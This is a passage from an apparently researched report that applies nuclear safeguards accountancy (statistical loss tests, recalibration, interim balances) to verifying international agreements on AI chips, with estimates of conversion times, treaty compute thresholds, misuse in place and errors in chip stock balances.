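Avenhaus and colleagues compared the tests over 60 five-day periods, which is a year and a half of operation at 200 working days a year. They assumed that nobody recalibrated an instrument during that time and set the false-alarm probability for the whole sequence at 5%. They tried nine loss patterns (three shapes, each with three starting dates) and a constant loss in every period. The table gives the results for a total loss of 50 kg.

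| When material disappears | Loss in each affected period | Running total of MUF | Separate residual tests | Two-sided cumulative residual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 periods in a row | 1.25 kg | 6–12% | 25–39% | 96–99.9% |
| Two blocks of six periods | 4.2 kg | 6–9% | 99.6–99.9% | 99.9% |
| Every fifth period, eight times | 6.25 kg | 6–9% | 55–77% | 94.5–99.9% |
| All 60 periods | 0.83 kg | 8.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

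For the nine patterns, the cumulative residual test performs nearly as well as the best possible test with advance knowledge of the pattern. The running total detects losses only slightly more often than it raises false alarms. When the total loss is 30 kg, the cumulative residual test still detects it 49–98% of the time, depending on the pattern, compared with 5–8% for the running total.

The residual test is slower than these percentages suggest. For a loss of 1.25 kg per period that began in period 21, the alarm came on average between periods 31 and 32, after more than 50 working days. By then about 14 kg was gone, almost two significant quantities. When the loss came in blocks starting in periods 10, 20 and 30, the average alarm came in periods 14, 23 and 33. (The text of the study gives a delay of 10–14 periods for these blocks, which does not match its own table.)

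The starting date matters most for slow losses. When the loss ran from period 1 to period 40, the alarm came on average around period 50, after the removals had ended. The 99.8% detection probability for that pattern is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could have stopped the diversion.

### What recalibration changes

The running total performs poorly because systematic error persists from period to period. Over the 60 periods, this error raises the standard deviation of the total to 154 kg, so a 50 kg loss is about a third of a standard deviation. The same persistence helps the residual test, because a constant bias is easy to predict.

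The benefit of recalibration depends on how often the operator does it. The next table uses the error model of Avenhaus and colleagues and assumes that each recalibration replaces the systematic errors in the transfer measurements with new, independent ones.

| Recalibration | σ over 300 working days | Chance that the overall balance detects a 50 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 154 kg | 9% |
| Every 60 working days | 69 kg | 18% |
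| Every 20 working days | 40 kg | 34% |
| Every 5 working days | 20.8 kg | 78% |

These chances are the same for every loss pattern, including a constant loss. Most of the benefit comes from the input measurement. Recalibrating it alone every five working days would reduce σ to 39 kg.

Such frequent recalibration may be impractical, given how long it took to calibrate the tanks at Rokkasho. Recalibration also helps only if it removes the error. Avenhaus and Spannagel point out that some systematic errors show up only when several laboratories measure the same material and compare results. If a laboratory recalibrates every week against the same faulty standard, the error from that standard persists all year.

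Recalibration can also distort the results of a residual test. A new calibration changes the bias, and this change looks like the start or end of a loss unless inspectors allow for it in the calculation.

### A constant loss in every period

A diverter who takes the same amount in every period defeats the residual test. For a diversion totaling 50 kg, Avenhaus and colleagues found that all three residual tests they tried had detection probabilities of about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The tests based on running totals reached about 9%.

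When the diverter takes 500 kg in total, each removal is 8.3 kg every five working days, which is more than a significant quantity. Running totals detect this with 90–94% probability. The residual tests detect it with only 22–50% probability, and the cumulative test that did best on the other nine patterns detects it with 26% probability. Gupta also notes that a test on summed residuals cannot detect a uniform loss in all periods.

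Avenhaus and colleagues therefore recommend using two tests together, one on the running total of MUF and one on the residuals. Inspectors can keep the overall false-alarm probability at or below 5% by allowing 2.5% for each test, since the chance of an alarm from either cannot exceed the sum of the two. This stricter limit makes each test only slightly less sensitive. For a single test of the overall balance, the constant loss that can be detected with 95% probability rises from 508 to 557 kg without recalibration, and from 68 to 75 kg with recalibration every five working days.

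Some analysts suggested running a battery of tests, each designed for a particular loss pattern. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected the idea as impractical because nobody could control the overall false-alarm probability.

Even when two tests are paired, a constant loss of 50 kg over the 60 periods will probably escape both unless the operator recalibrates often. To escape detection this way, the diverter has to start with the first balance and continue at the same rate. Inspectors could make that harder by guarding the plant especially closely during the first few months, so that they have a reliable baseline for later predictions.

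The residual test also depends on accurate error figures. Inspectors must know the size of the errors and how errors in different periods are related before they can calculate the residuals. For a running total, they need this information only to set the threshold. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well residual tests work when the figures are wrong. This is a serious question because the IAEA had difficulty getting reliable figures at Tokai.

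### From one-day to ten-day balances

Even with a residual test, closing the balance more often can make slow losses harder to detect. The Karlsruhe workshop examined a loss of about 30 kg with a two-sided test on the sum of the residuals. Gupta reports a detection probability above 95% when the diverter took the material over 10 to 30 days. When the loss was spread over 40 to 200 days, the probability rose from about 25% with daily closings to 78% with closings every ten days.

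Inventory errors help explain the difference. In this simulation, the errors of the two inventories in each balance had a combined standard deviation of about 3 kg. If someone takes 30 kg over 200 days, the loss in a one-day balance is only 0.15 kg, or 5% of that standard deviation, while the loss in a ten-day balance is 1.5 kg, or 50%.

The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of longer intervals. The simulated loss began only after 21 periods without loss. If that number stayed the same for every interval, as Gupta's wording suggests, the ten-day schedule provided about 210 loss-free days for estimating the bias, and the one-day schedule only 21. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the longer baseline.

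Inspectors can test at intervals different from the operator's closing interval. They could test daily balances for sudden losses and sums of ten daily balances for slow ones, provided they divide the permitted false-alarm probability between the two tests.

### A strong yearly test with interim checks

Inspectors can split the false-alarm probability the same way between a yearly test and a series of interim tests. The following figures use the measurement errors from Avenhaus and Frick's example, where σ is about 8 kg for the year. In the combined schedule, the yearly test has a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, and the twelve monthly tests share another 2.5%.

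| Schedule | 32 kg taken evenly over the year | 8 kg taken within one month |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test only | 99%, at the end of the year | 26%, at the end of the year |
| Monthly tests only | 59%, during the year | 80%, at the end of that month |
| Both | At least 98%, by the end of the year | 73%, at the end of that month |

The combined schedule loses about one percentage point of detection probability on the slow loss and seven on the sudden one. Its guaranteed detection probability is still slightly lower than that of a single overall balance, which is consistent with the theorem favouring a single balance, but it avoids the large loss of power from using monthly tests alone. It speeds up detection mainly for sudden losses, because the slow loss will often go undetected until the yearly test.

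A yearly test also has a political use. Avenhaus notes that states need an official finding at fixed dates, which a test that runs until the next alarm cannot provide.

If monthly balances are too expensive, a single interim balance can still speed up detection. *Accountancy under Typical Operational Strategies used in Tritium Processing* (Avenhaus and Spannagel, 1993) presents such a schedule for a laboratory that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. During the year, small amounts of tritium leave the process in waste and collect in a tank, where staff can estimate them only roughly. At the end of the year, staff return the waste to the process, clean it and measure everything accurately. Inspectors test that year-end balance and one interim balance, whose date is chosen at random.

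The year-end balance is much more accurate than the interim balance. With the study's figures and a year of ten periods, the year-end balance has a standard deviation of 0.014 g. The interim balance's standard deviation grows from 0.047 g after one period to 0.135 g after nine, because each transfer to the waste tank adds its own error. A reprocessing plant is in a similar position if the operator flushes it out once a year and estimates the contents of the columns between flushes.

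Suppose 0.5 g of tritium disappears evenly over the year. The year-end test is almost certain to detect the loss. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability, adding the random interim test cuts the expected detection time from 12 months to about 8. A perfectly accurate interim balance would cut it to 6. With both tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is almost 10%.

For a sudden loss, the benefit depends on when it happens. Take a year of twelve months and an interim check that is equally likely at the end of any of the first eleven, and assume that it never misses. A loss on the first day then goes undetected for 6 months on average instead of 12. For a loss exactly halfway through the year, the average wait falls from 6 months to 4.6. (The study's own formula would give 1.4 months in the second case, because it leaves out the possibility that the interim check has already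 taken place.)

On timing alone, a random date has no clear advantage over a fixed one. An accurate check fixed at midyear would limit the wait to six months for every sudden loss, whereas a random check might come in the first month, and a diverter who saw the inspectors leave could act at once, with eleven months until the next check. The advantage of a random date is that nobody can prepare for it by borrowing material or adjusting records. To keep that advantage without giving the diverter a safe period, inspectors could decide at random at the end of every month whether to check. With a one-in-four chance each month, the average wait would be just under four months at most, and the scheme would require about three interim checks a year.

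An inspectorate with several sites also has to decide where to send its inspectors. *Distributing inspections in space and time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2013) considers a group of identical facilities that are all inspected at the beginning and end of the period and share a limited number of interim inspections. The problem is difficult because an adversary can choose both the site and the date. Analysts had solved only special cases, and from these Avenhaus and Krieger conjectured a simple general solution.

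## How quickly diverted AI chips could be put to use

The deadline for detecting diverted chips depends on their conversion time, the time from diversion to the forbidden result. It has two parts:

Conversion time = set-up time + computing time

Set-up time covers moving the chips, installing them, supplying power and cooling, and connecting them to each other. Computing time is how long the chips must then run. A short formula gives computing time, but set-up time depends on how much the diverter has prepared.

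### Moving and installing the chips

Transport is probably the quickest step. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 10,000 of them fill 1,250 servers, which weigh roughly 160 tonnes in total. A dozen or so lorries could carry them. Finding somewhere to run them is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate what sites of different sizes need:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Building and cooling |
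|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |

Manufacturers already sell the container version as a finished product, so someone with a suitable electricity connection could start using 100 chips soon after they arrived. A 10 MW site would have to be built, which would probably take months.

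The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives countries 120 days to find all their clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared facilities. According to its commentary, the move could take longer if countries have to build more data-centre space. The deadline is a poor guide to how long a single secret move would take, because it covers a whole country and includes the search for the chips.

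A diverter can also prepare the site before taking any chips. A cautious chip agreement would assume, as the IAEA does for plutonium, that this preparation is complete, so power, cooling and network cables would already be in place. The diverter would then only have to transport, install and test the chips. That might take days for 1,000 chips and a few weeks for 10,000, but these figures are guesses.

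A diverter's preparations can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that other countries might notice a hall for 10,000 chips before any chips went missing, and would be less likely to notice one for 1,000.

### Computing time

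Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it repeatedly on data. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, called its training compute. The time it takes is

Computing time = training compute ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

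At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second together deliver 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases.

| Training compute (operations) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
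| 10^23 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, according to the draft treaty. A run of that size would take 1,000 chips about three months.

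For short runs, set-up makes up most of the conversion time. If set-up takes two weeks, 10,000 chips can complete 10^24 operations 17 days after the diversion, with only three of those days spent computing. 10^26 operations would take them about 300 days in total, so the set-up time hardly matters.

Slow diversion shortens the warning time, as it does with plutonium. Suppose someone removes 10,000 chips at a steady rate over 300 days and puts each one to work immediately. By the time the last chip arrives, the others have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The rest of a 10^26-operation run then takes about 140 days instead of 290, provided the operator can add chips to a run in progress.

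Unlike plutonium in a weapon, diverted chips can be returned after use. Suppose that one week after a yearly count, someone removes 1,000 chips, spends two weeks setting them up, trains a model with 10^24 operations in 29 days and then returns them. At the next count, every serial number is present and MUF is zero. If closings are further apart than the conversion time plus the time needed to return the chips, inspectors may miss such a diversion.

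### How realistic the assumptions are

A speed of 10^15 operations a second is about right for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but now used by some developers for much of their training. The draft treaty assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation and calls these parameters "realistic but optimistic". Using them would divide every time in the table by about 2.5. The 290-day run would take 116 days, and 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days instead of 18.

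Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs roughly 2.2 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish the 290-day run in about 130 days. Inspectors who simply count chips have to recalculate the table for every generation, which they can avoid by keeping their accounts in H100-equivalents.

Reported training runs suggest that 40% utilisation is slightly high. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, or 34% of the assumed peak speed. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours for DeepSeek-V3 on a chip of similar speed, which gives 30% using the draft treaty's compute figure for that model. A diverter with a hastily assembled cluster would probably do worse than either company. Inspectors setting a deadline should still prefer a slightly high figure, because they would then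 check too early rather than too late.

The formula covers only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that companies first use computing power for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. If the final run accounted for a third of the total, a diverter who did all of this work on diverted chips would need three times as long as the table indicates. But someone who repeats a known method can skip most of the experiments, and a state could run small ones on declared chips before diverting anything. A cautious deadline should therefore not include time for experiments.

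### New models, modified models and extra copies

Diverted chips could also be used to improve an existing model beyond what the draft treaty allows. Developers usually train a model on a large body of data and then improve it in a second stage called post-training, which can take far less compute. The treaty bans new training above 10^24 operations and post-training of existing models above 10^23. With 1,000 chips, it takes 3 days to reach the post-training limit, compared with 29 days for the limit on new training.

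The draft needs the lower limit because many powerful models already exist. It counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the model's parameters) for many of these, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An agreement cannot recall the published weights, but it can try to stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve the models.

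If the agreement forbids running certain models, diverted chips need almost no computing time to break it. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single eight-chip H100 server. Copying it there at one gigabyte a second takes about seven minutes. A thousand diverted chips could run 125 copies, each working on many tasks at once. The conversion time is therefore little more than the set-up time, and the forbidden activity starts as soon as the first server runs the model.

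The diverter must already have the weights, and what the copies can do depends on the model. The draft's commentary said that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. It also said that monitoring would get harder if models became more capable before an agreement began, so its assessment may not hold for later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers can now improve a finished model's results by giving it more compute while it runs. This makes extra chips more valuable even to someone who does not train models.

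A single deadline for all three uses would therefore have to be the one for running copies of a model. That might be a few days, regardless of how long the model took to train.

### How better algorithms shorten the deadline

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. A commonly used 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is that the required compute falls by a factor of about three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, at that rate, if a model needed 10,000 H100s in 2022, about 1,000 would have been enough two years later.

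Later estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched the capability of older ones with less compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but it had little data and called the method "quite unreliable".

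*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that the gains depend on the size of the training run, which is a reason to doubt any single rate of algorithmic progress. An earlier estimate put the total improvement over ten years at 22,000 times, or 2.7 times a year. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be just 20 times, less than the gain from better hardware. Most of the progress at large scale came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

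An average rate can mislead inspectors if progress comes in a few large steps. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the average rate. Another step of that size would cut a 290-day computing time to 40 days, possibly without warning.

The next table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to match the capability that now requires 10^26 operations.

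| Yearly fall in required compute | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 290 days | 145 days | 72 days |
| 3 times | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 6 times | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 10 times | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |

At all but the slowest of these rates, a deadline that was safe at signing would be far too long two years later. The parties would have to revise it at least once a year, and immediately after a major discovery. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds and the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but these changes lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept them.

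Better algorithms also make very long runs pointless, since someone who waits can start later and still finish sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing. In the simplest version, with a fixed number of chips and a method that stays the same once training starts, the limit is

Longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ ln(yearly improvement factor) years

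That is about 11 months if the required compute falls by a factor of three each year, and about five months if it falls by a factor of ten. The eight-year entries in the earlier table therefore overstate how safe a small diversion is. At the slower rate, the owner of 1,000 chips could wait two years and then train for 11 months. It would then take them 2.9 years instead of eight to match the capability that now requires 10^26 operations.

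The diverter benefits from new methods only if it can learn of them or discover them itself, which is why the draft treaty restricts research on training algorithms as well as training. It is uncertain how well such restrictions would work, so inspectors could not safely assume that progress had stopped.

### Thresholds and time assumptions in proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set no compute threshold because they deal mainly with verification methods. The other four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 operations and set no cluster limit. The remaining three limit both training compute and the size of an unregulated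 cluster.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | Largest unregulated cluster | Time for that cluster to reach the regulated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | 18 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17 operations a second, about 100 H100s | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18 operations a second, about 1,000 H100s | 290 days |

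The last column assumes 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. It shows that a cluster limit implies a conversion time, even if the proposal doesn't include one. Under the draft treaty, a cluster at the limit can reach the monitored level within weeks but needs five years to reach the banned level, or two years under the draft's own assumptions about speed. The drafters wanted a limit that few private owners would exceed, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

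These times hold only if the clusters stay separate. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips together contain just over 1,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in 29 days. The draft treaty prohibits owners from networking small clusters to get around the limit, but inspectors do not routinely visit the sites where such chips are kept. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would drop to about five after one year and about two after the second.

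The threshold for the ban itself ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, or from three days to eight years on 10,000 chips. Other proposals are mostly at the strict end. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a ban above 10^24 operations, to be updated as techniques improved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25. Low thresholds leave a margin in case algorithms improve, but they also mean that a few hundred chips could complete a forbidden run.

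The proposals give less detail about time than about compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so a run at the draft treaty's limit could fall well outside that scope. The draft treaty suggests that "breakout time", the time from a group's first attempt to build superintelligence until it succeeds, might be a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them. It accepts a shorter breakout time so that people can keep using existing AI systems, and relies on monitoring to compensate.

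Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a different kind of violation would take. In his model, two countries have paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes its whole programme at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the same attempt takes 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to detect the violation would therefore catch the follower before it reached the leader's level if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

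Detection is not enough in Gan's model, because the leader must also have time to respond:

Detection delay + response time < catch-up time

The figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 12 months from an existing scenario and assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. The model still supports shortening deadlines even if algorithms stop improving, because a growing stock of chips lets a violator work faster. The draft treaty would allow its governing council to cap yearly chip production partly for this reason.

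### Misuse in place

A state may be able to break the treaty without moving any chips. Suppose it declares a data centre with 10,000 chips for running approved models and secretly uses them to train a new one. The book stock is 10,000 and the inspectors count 10,000, so MUF is zero. After 29 days the chips have performed 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Closing the balance every day, or even every hour, would not reveal this, because no chips are missing.

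Chips misused in place also need no set-up time, because they already have power, cooling and a fast network. But if the secret work displaces declared work, users may notice slower service. The diverter therefore has to choose between moving chips, which may leave a shortfall in the balance, and using them where inspectors know to look.

To detect misuse in place, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. The draft treaty lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring features built into the chips, and repeating declared jobs to see whether they give the declared results. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the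 chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

Baker and colleagues describe one method that is a form of accountancy. Inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre has done, for example from its power use, and compare the total with the declared jobs. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs and verified idle time account for 6.9 million, 300,000 are missing. At 40% utilisation, those missing chip-hours could perform 4.3 × 10^23 operations, more than four times the draft treaty's limit for post-training.

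Such a balance has the same weakness as a plutonium balance, because inspectors have to measure computing rather than count it. A 1% error over a year on 10,000 chips is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, more than enough for a training run that the draft treaty would ban. Baker and colleagues say determined states could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance sooner.

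AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what inspectors could do now. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and records of chip use. This requires no new technology, but it would give a rival government's inspectors access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. It also covers only the laboratories that inspectors can enter, so the parties would still need chip accounts to detect chips moved elsewhere.

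## How errors in a chip balance behave when it is closed more often

Chip accounts will contain errors even though inspectors count chips instead of measuring them. Closing the balance more often can make a diversion easier or harder to detect, depending on how these errors change with the length of the balance period. Cut-off errors recur at every closing, however short the period. Errors in recording shipments, failures and scrapping build up over time, so a shorter period contains fewer of them. A mistake in the opening stock may appear in the first balance, or it may cancel out of every balance.

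### Chips in transit on the closing date

In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 chips, 320 were on a lorry during the quarterly count, although the buyer had already recorded their receipt. They arrive the next day. Because the receipt is in the old quarter's books, the next balance will show a surplus of 320 if nothing is in transit when it closes. The effect on any balance is

Cut-off error = chips missed at closing − chips missed at opening

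where the chips missed are those that the books include but the count does not. If about 320 chips are on the road on both dates, the error almost disappears. It is large only when the number in transit changes a lot between closings.

When a year's monthly balances are added together, the interim figures cancel, as interim inventories do in a plutonium balance. But a single monthly balance still has the errors of two closings, as many as a yearly one. Its error shrinks only if the period between closings is shorter than the delivery delay. For example, if deliveries take two weeks and inspectors close the balance every week, many of the same chips are in transit at both closings, so some of the error cancels.

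Published figures on how long AI chips spend in transit are hard to find. The closest substitute is the lag between manufacture and sale. Epoch AI assumes that factories finish a chip's processor about ten weeks before the complete chip is sold, and begin packaging it with its memory about eight weeks before. Some finished chips wait much longer. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s (an upgraded H100) in stock at the end of 2025, all of which would have been missing from an account that began with the first sale.

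Companies' reporting dates add to the problem. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. If one party to an agreement reported production and another reported sales, a gap of that size could look like a diversion.

### Failures, scrapping and misreported shipments

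The total error in recording what enters or leaves the stock grows as the period between closings gets longer. If a clerk enters 80 eight-chip servers as 88, the books gain 64 chips that do not exist. Mistakes like this go in both directions and partly cancel over a year, but unrecorded scrapping always makes chips appear to be missing, so its effect accumulates.

How many chips might be scrapped without being recorded depends on how often chips fail, and published failure rates differ widely. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that about 5% of AI chips in data centres fail each year. CNAS took the 0.9% annual rate implied by Nvidia's specification for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and multiplied it by about five because chips in Titan, an American supercomputer, had failed about five times as often as their specification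 implied.

Titan's chips failed at a rate considerably higher than 5% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives them an average life of about 2.8 years, which means about 30% failed each year if the failure rate was constant. Some of the original chips failed unusually early, and replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

More recent figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days and faulty chip memory 72 times. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that this equals about 9% of the chips a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher rate from IBM, whose AI clusters had a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

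These rates count different things, and none measures how often owners scrap chips. An interruption may end with a restart, and a vendor may repair a broken part. In a blog post on how long AI chips last, Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. This is a company's claim about its own equipment, but it suggests that owners could scrap far fewer chips than the failure rates imply.

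A failed chip causes no error in the balance if staff record what happened to it. Suppose 9% of 100,000 chips fail in a year and staff throw away 1% of the failed chips without recording it. The yearly balance will be 90 chips short, and each monthly balance will be seven or eight short. Someone who stole 90 chips a year would produce the same shortfall. Closing the balance more often does not reduce the yearly total, but it lets inspectors ask about a missing chip while staff may still remember it.

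Chips away for repair behave like chips in transit. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, and says this may be too low. With 9,000 failures a year and five days for each, about 120 chips would be away at any closing. If repairs took a month, about 740 would be away. A vendor may also send back a different chip, in which case the count balances but one serial number is missing and an unfamiliar one appears.

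### Adding the errors together

The next table shows how the errors combine for a stock of 100,000 chips. It assumes, for illustration, that the number of chips missed at a closing typically varies by 100, that random recording errors have a standard deviation of 120 chips over a year, and that systematic recording errors have a standard deviation of 60 chips.

| Contribution to the standard deviation | Yearly balance | Monthly balance | Weekly balance |
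|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off errors at two closings | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| Random recording errors | 120 | 35 | 17 |
| Systematic recording errors | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| All combined | 195 | 146 | 142 |

Closing the balance every week instead of once a year reduces its standard deviation by only about a quarter, because the cut-off errors remain. If someone takes 1,200 chips evenly over the year, the loss is six times the standard deviation of the yearly balance, and a test of that balance will almost certainly detect it. The loss in each monthly balance is 100 chips, or 0.7 times that balance's standard deviation. Separate monthly tests with the same 5% chance of a false alarm over the year would detect the loss only about 30% of the time.

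Chip inspectors can avoid most of this penalty because they can check individual chips as well as the total. They can trace each of the 320 chips on the lorry by its serial number and confirm a day later that it arrived, which removes the cut-off error but adds work. If 320 chips are in transit at every closing, inspectors have to trace 320 a year with yearly closing, 3,840 with monthly closing and 16,640 with weekly closing.

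A diverter could try to hide stolen chips by listing them as in transit. The parties could prevent this by setting a maximum delivery time, after which inspectors treat a chip as missing. That time has to be well below the timeliness goal, or a false listing alone could take up all the time inspectors have to detect the theft.

### A wrong opening stock

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has only 95,000, and nobody checks. The first full count will show a MUF of 5,000. The counted stock then becomes the opening stock of the next period, so the error does not return. Inspectors could mistake that first MUF for a diversion, so they need a full count at the start of an agreement, before they begin testing for losses.

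Closing the balance more often does not reveal an undeclared stock. If the country has 105,000 chips and declares 100,000, the hidden 5,000 are in neither the books nor the counts, so they don't affect the balance.

Parts can be hidden as well as finished chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, and had stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory. IFP thought the stockpile might be enough for around one million of Huawei's best chips. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a larger figure of more than 2.9 million dies from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. An opening inventory of finished chips would have missed these parts.

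Where inspectors cannot count the chips, they may have to estimate the stock at the start and end of a period. If they use the same method both times, a consistent error partly cancels when they subtract one estimate from the other. For example, if the method always overestimates by 5%, a real rise from 1 million to 1.2 million chips will look like a rise from 1.05 million to 1.26 million. The two stock estimates are too high by 50,000 and 60,000 chips, but the estimated change is too high by only 10,000.

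The error doesn't cancel if analysts change the method between closings. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after accounting for figures Amazon had disclosed. A balance that opened with the old estimate and closed with the new one would have shown 1.1 million chips missing. To avoid this, inspectors would have to recalculate the opening stock whenever they revise the method.

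The choice of unit can magnify a revision. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which versions of its own AI chips Google had bought. The estimated number of chips rose by about 5%, but the estimated computing power rose by 36%. In a balance that measures computing power in H100-equivalents, that correction would look like a large undeclared delivery.

### How well outsiders can estimate a stock

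In an informal online discussion of a possible deal to destroy AI chips, one participant thought that American and Chinese intelligence agencies could probably estimate each other's stocks to within 5% without much difficulty, and that this would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. The participant argued that countries would not start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist, and that governments could also help by proving how many chips they had.

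Another participant found this plausible but doubted that anyone could be confident of it. The participant pointed out that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by 50%, and that intelligence agencies might not do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also distrust documents from American chip makers. Both comments are informal opinions, and neither participant tested how accurate such an estimate would be.

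The 50% figure is easy to confirm from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which converts the estimates to equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, and gives 146,000 for SemiAnalysis and 95,000 for Bloomberg. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected output to fall to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000.

Other estimates widen the range. Epoch AI collected several for 2025, including one from the research firm Bernstein:

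| Source of the estimate | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000, for the newest model only |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |

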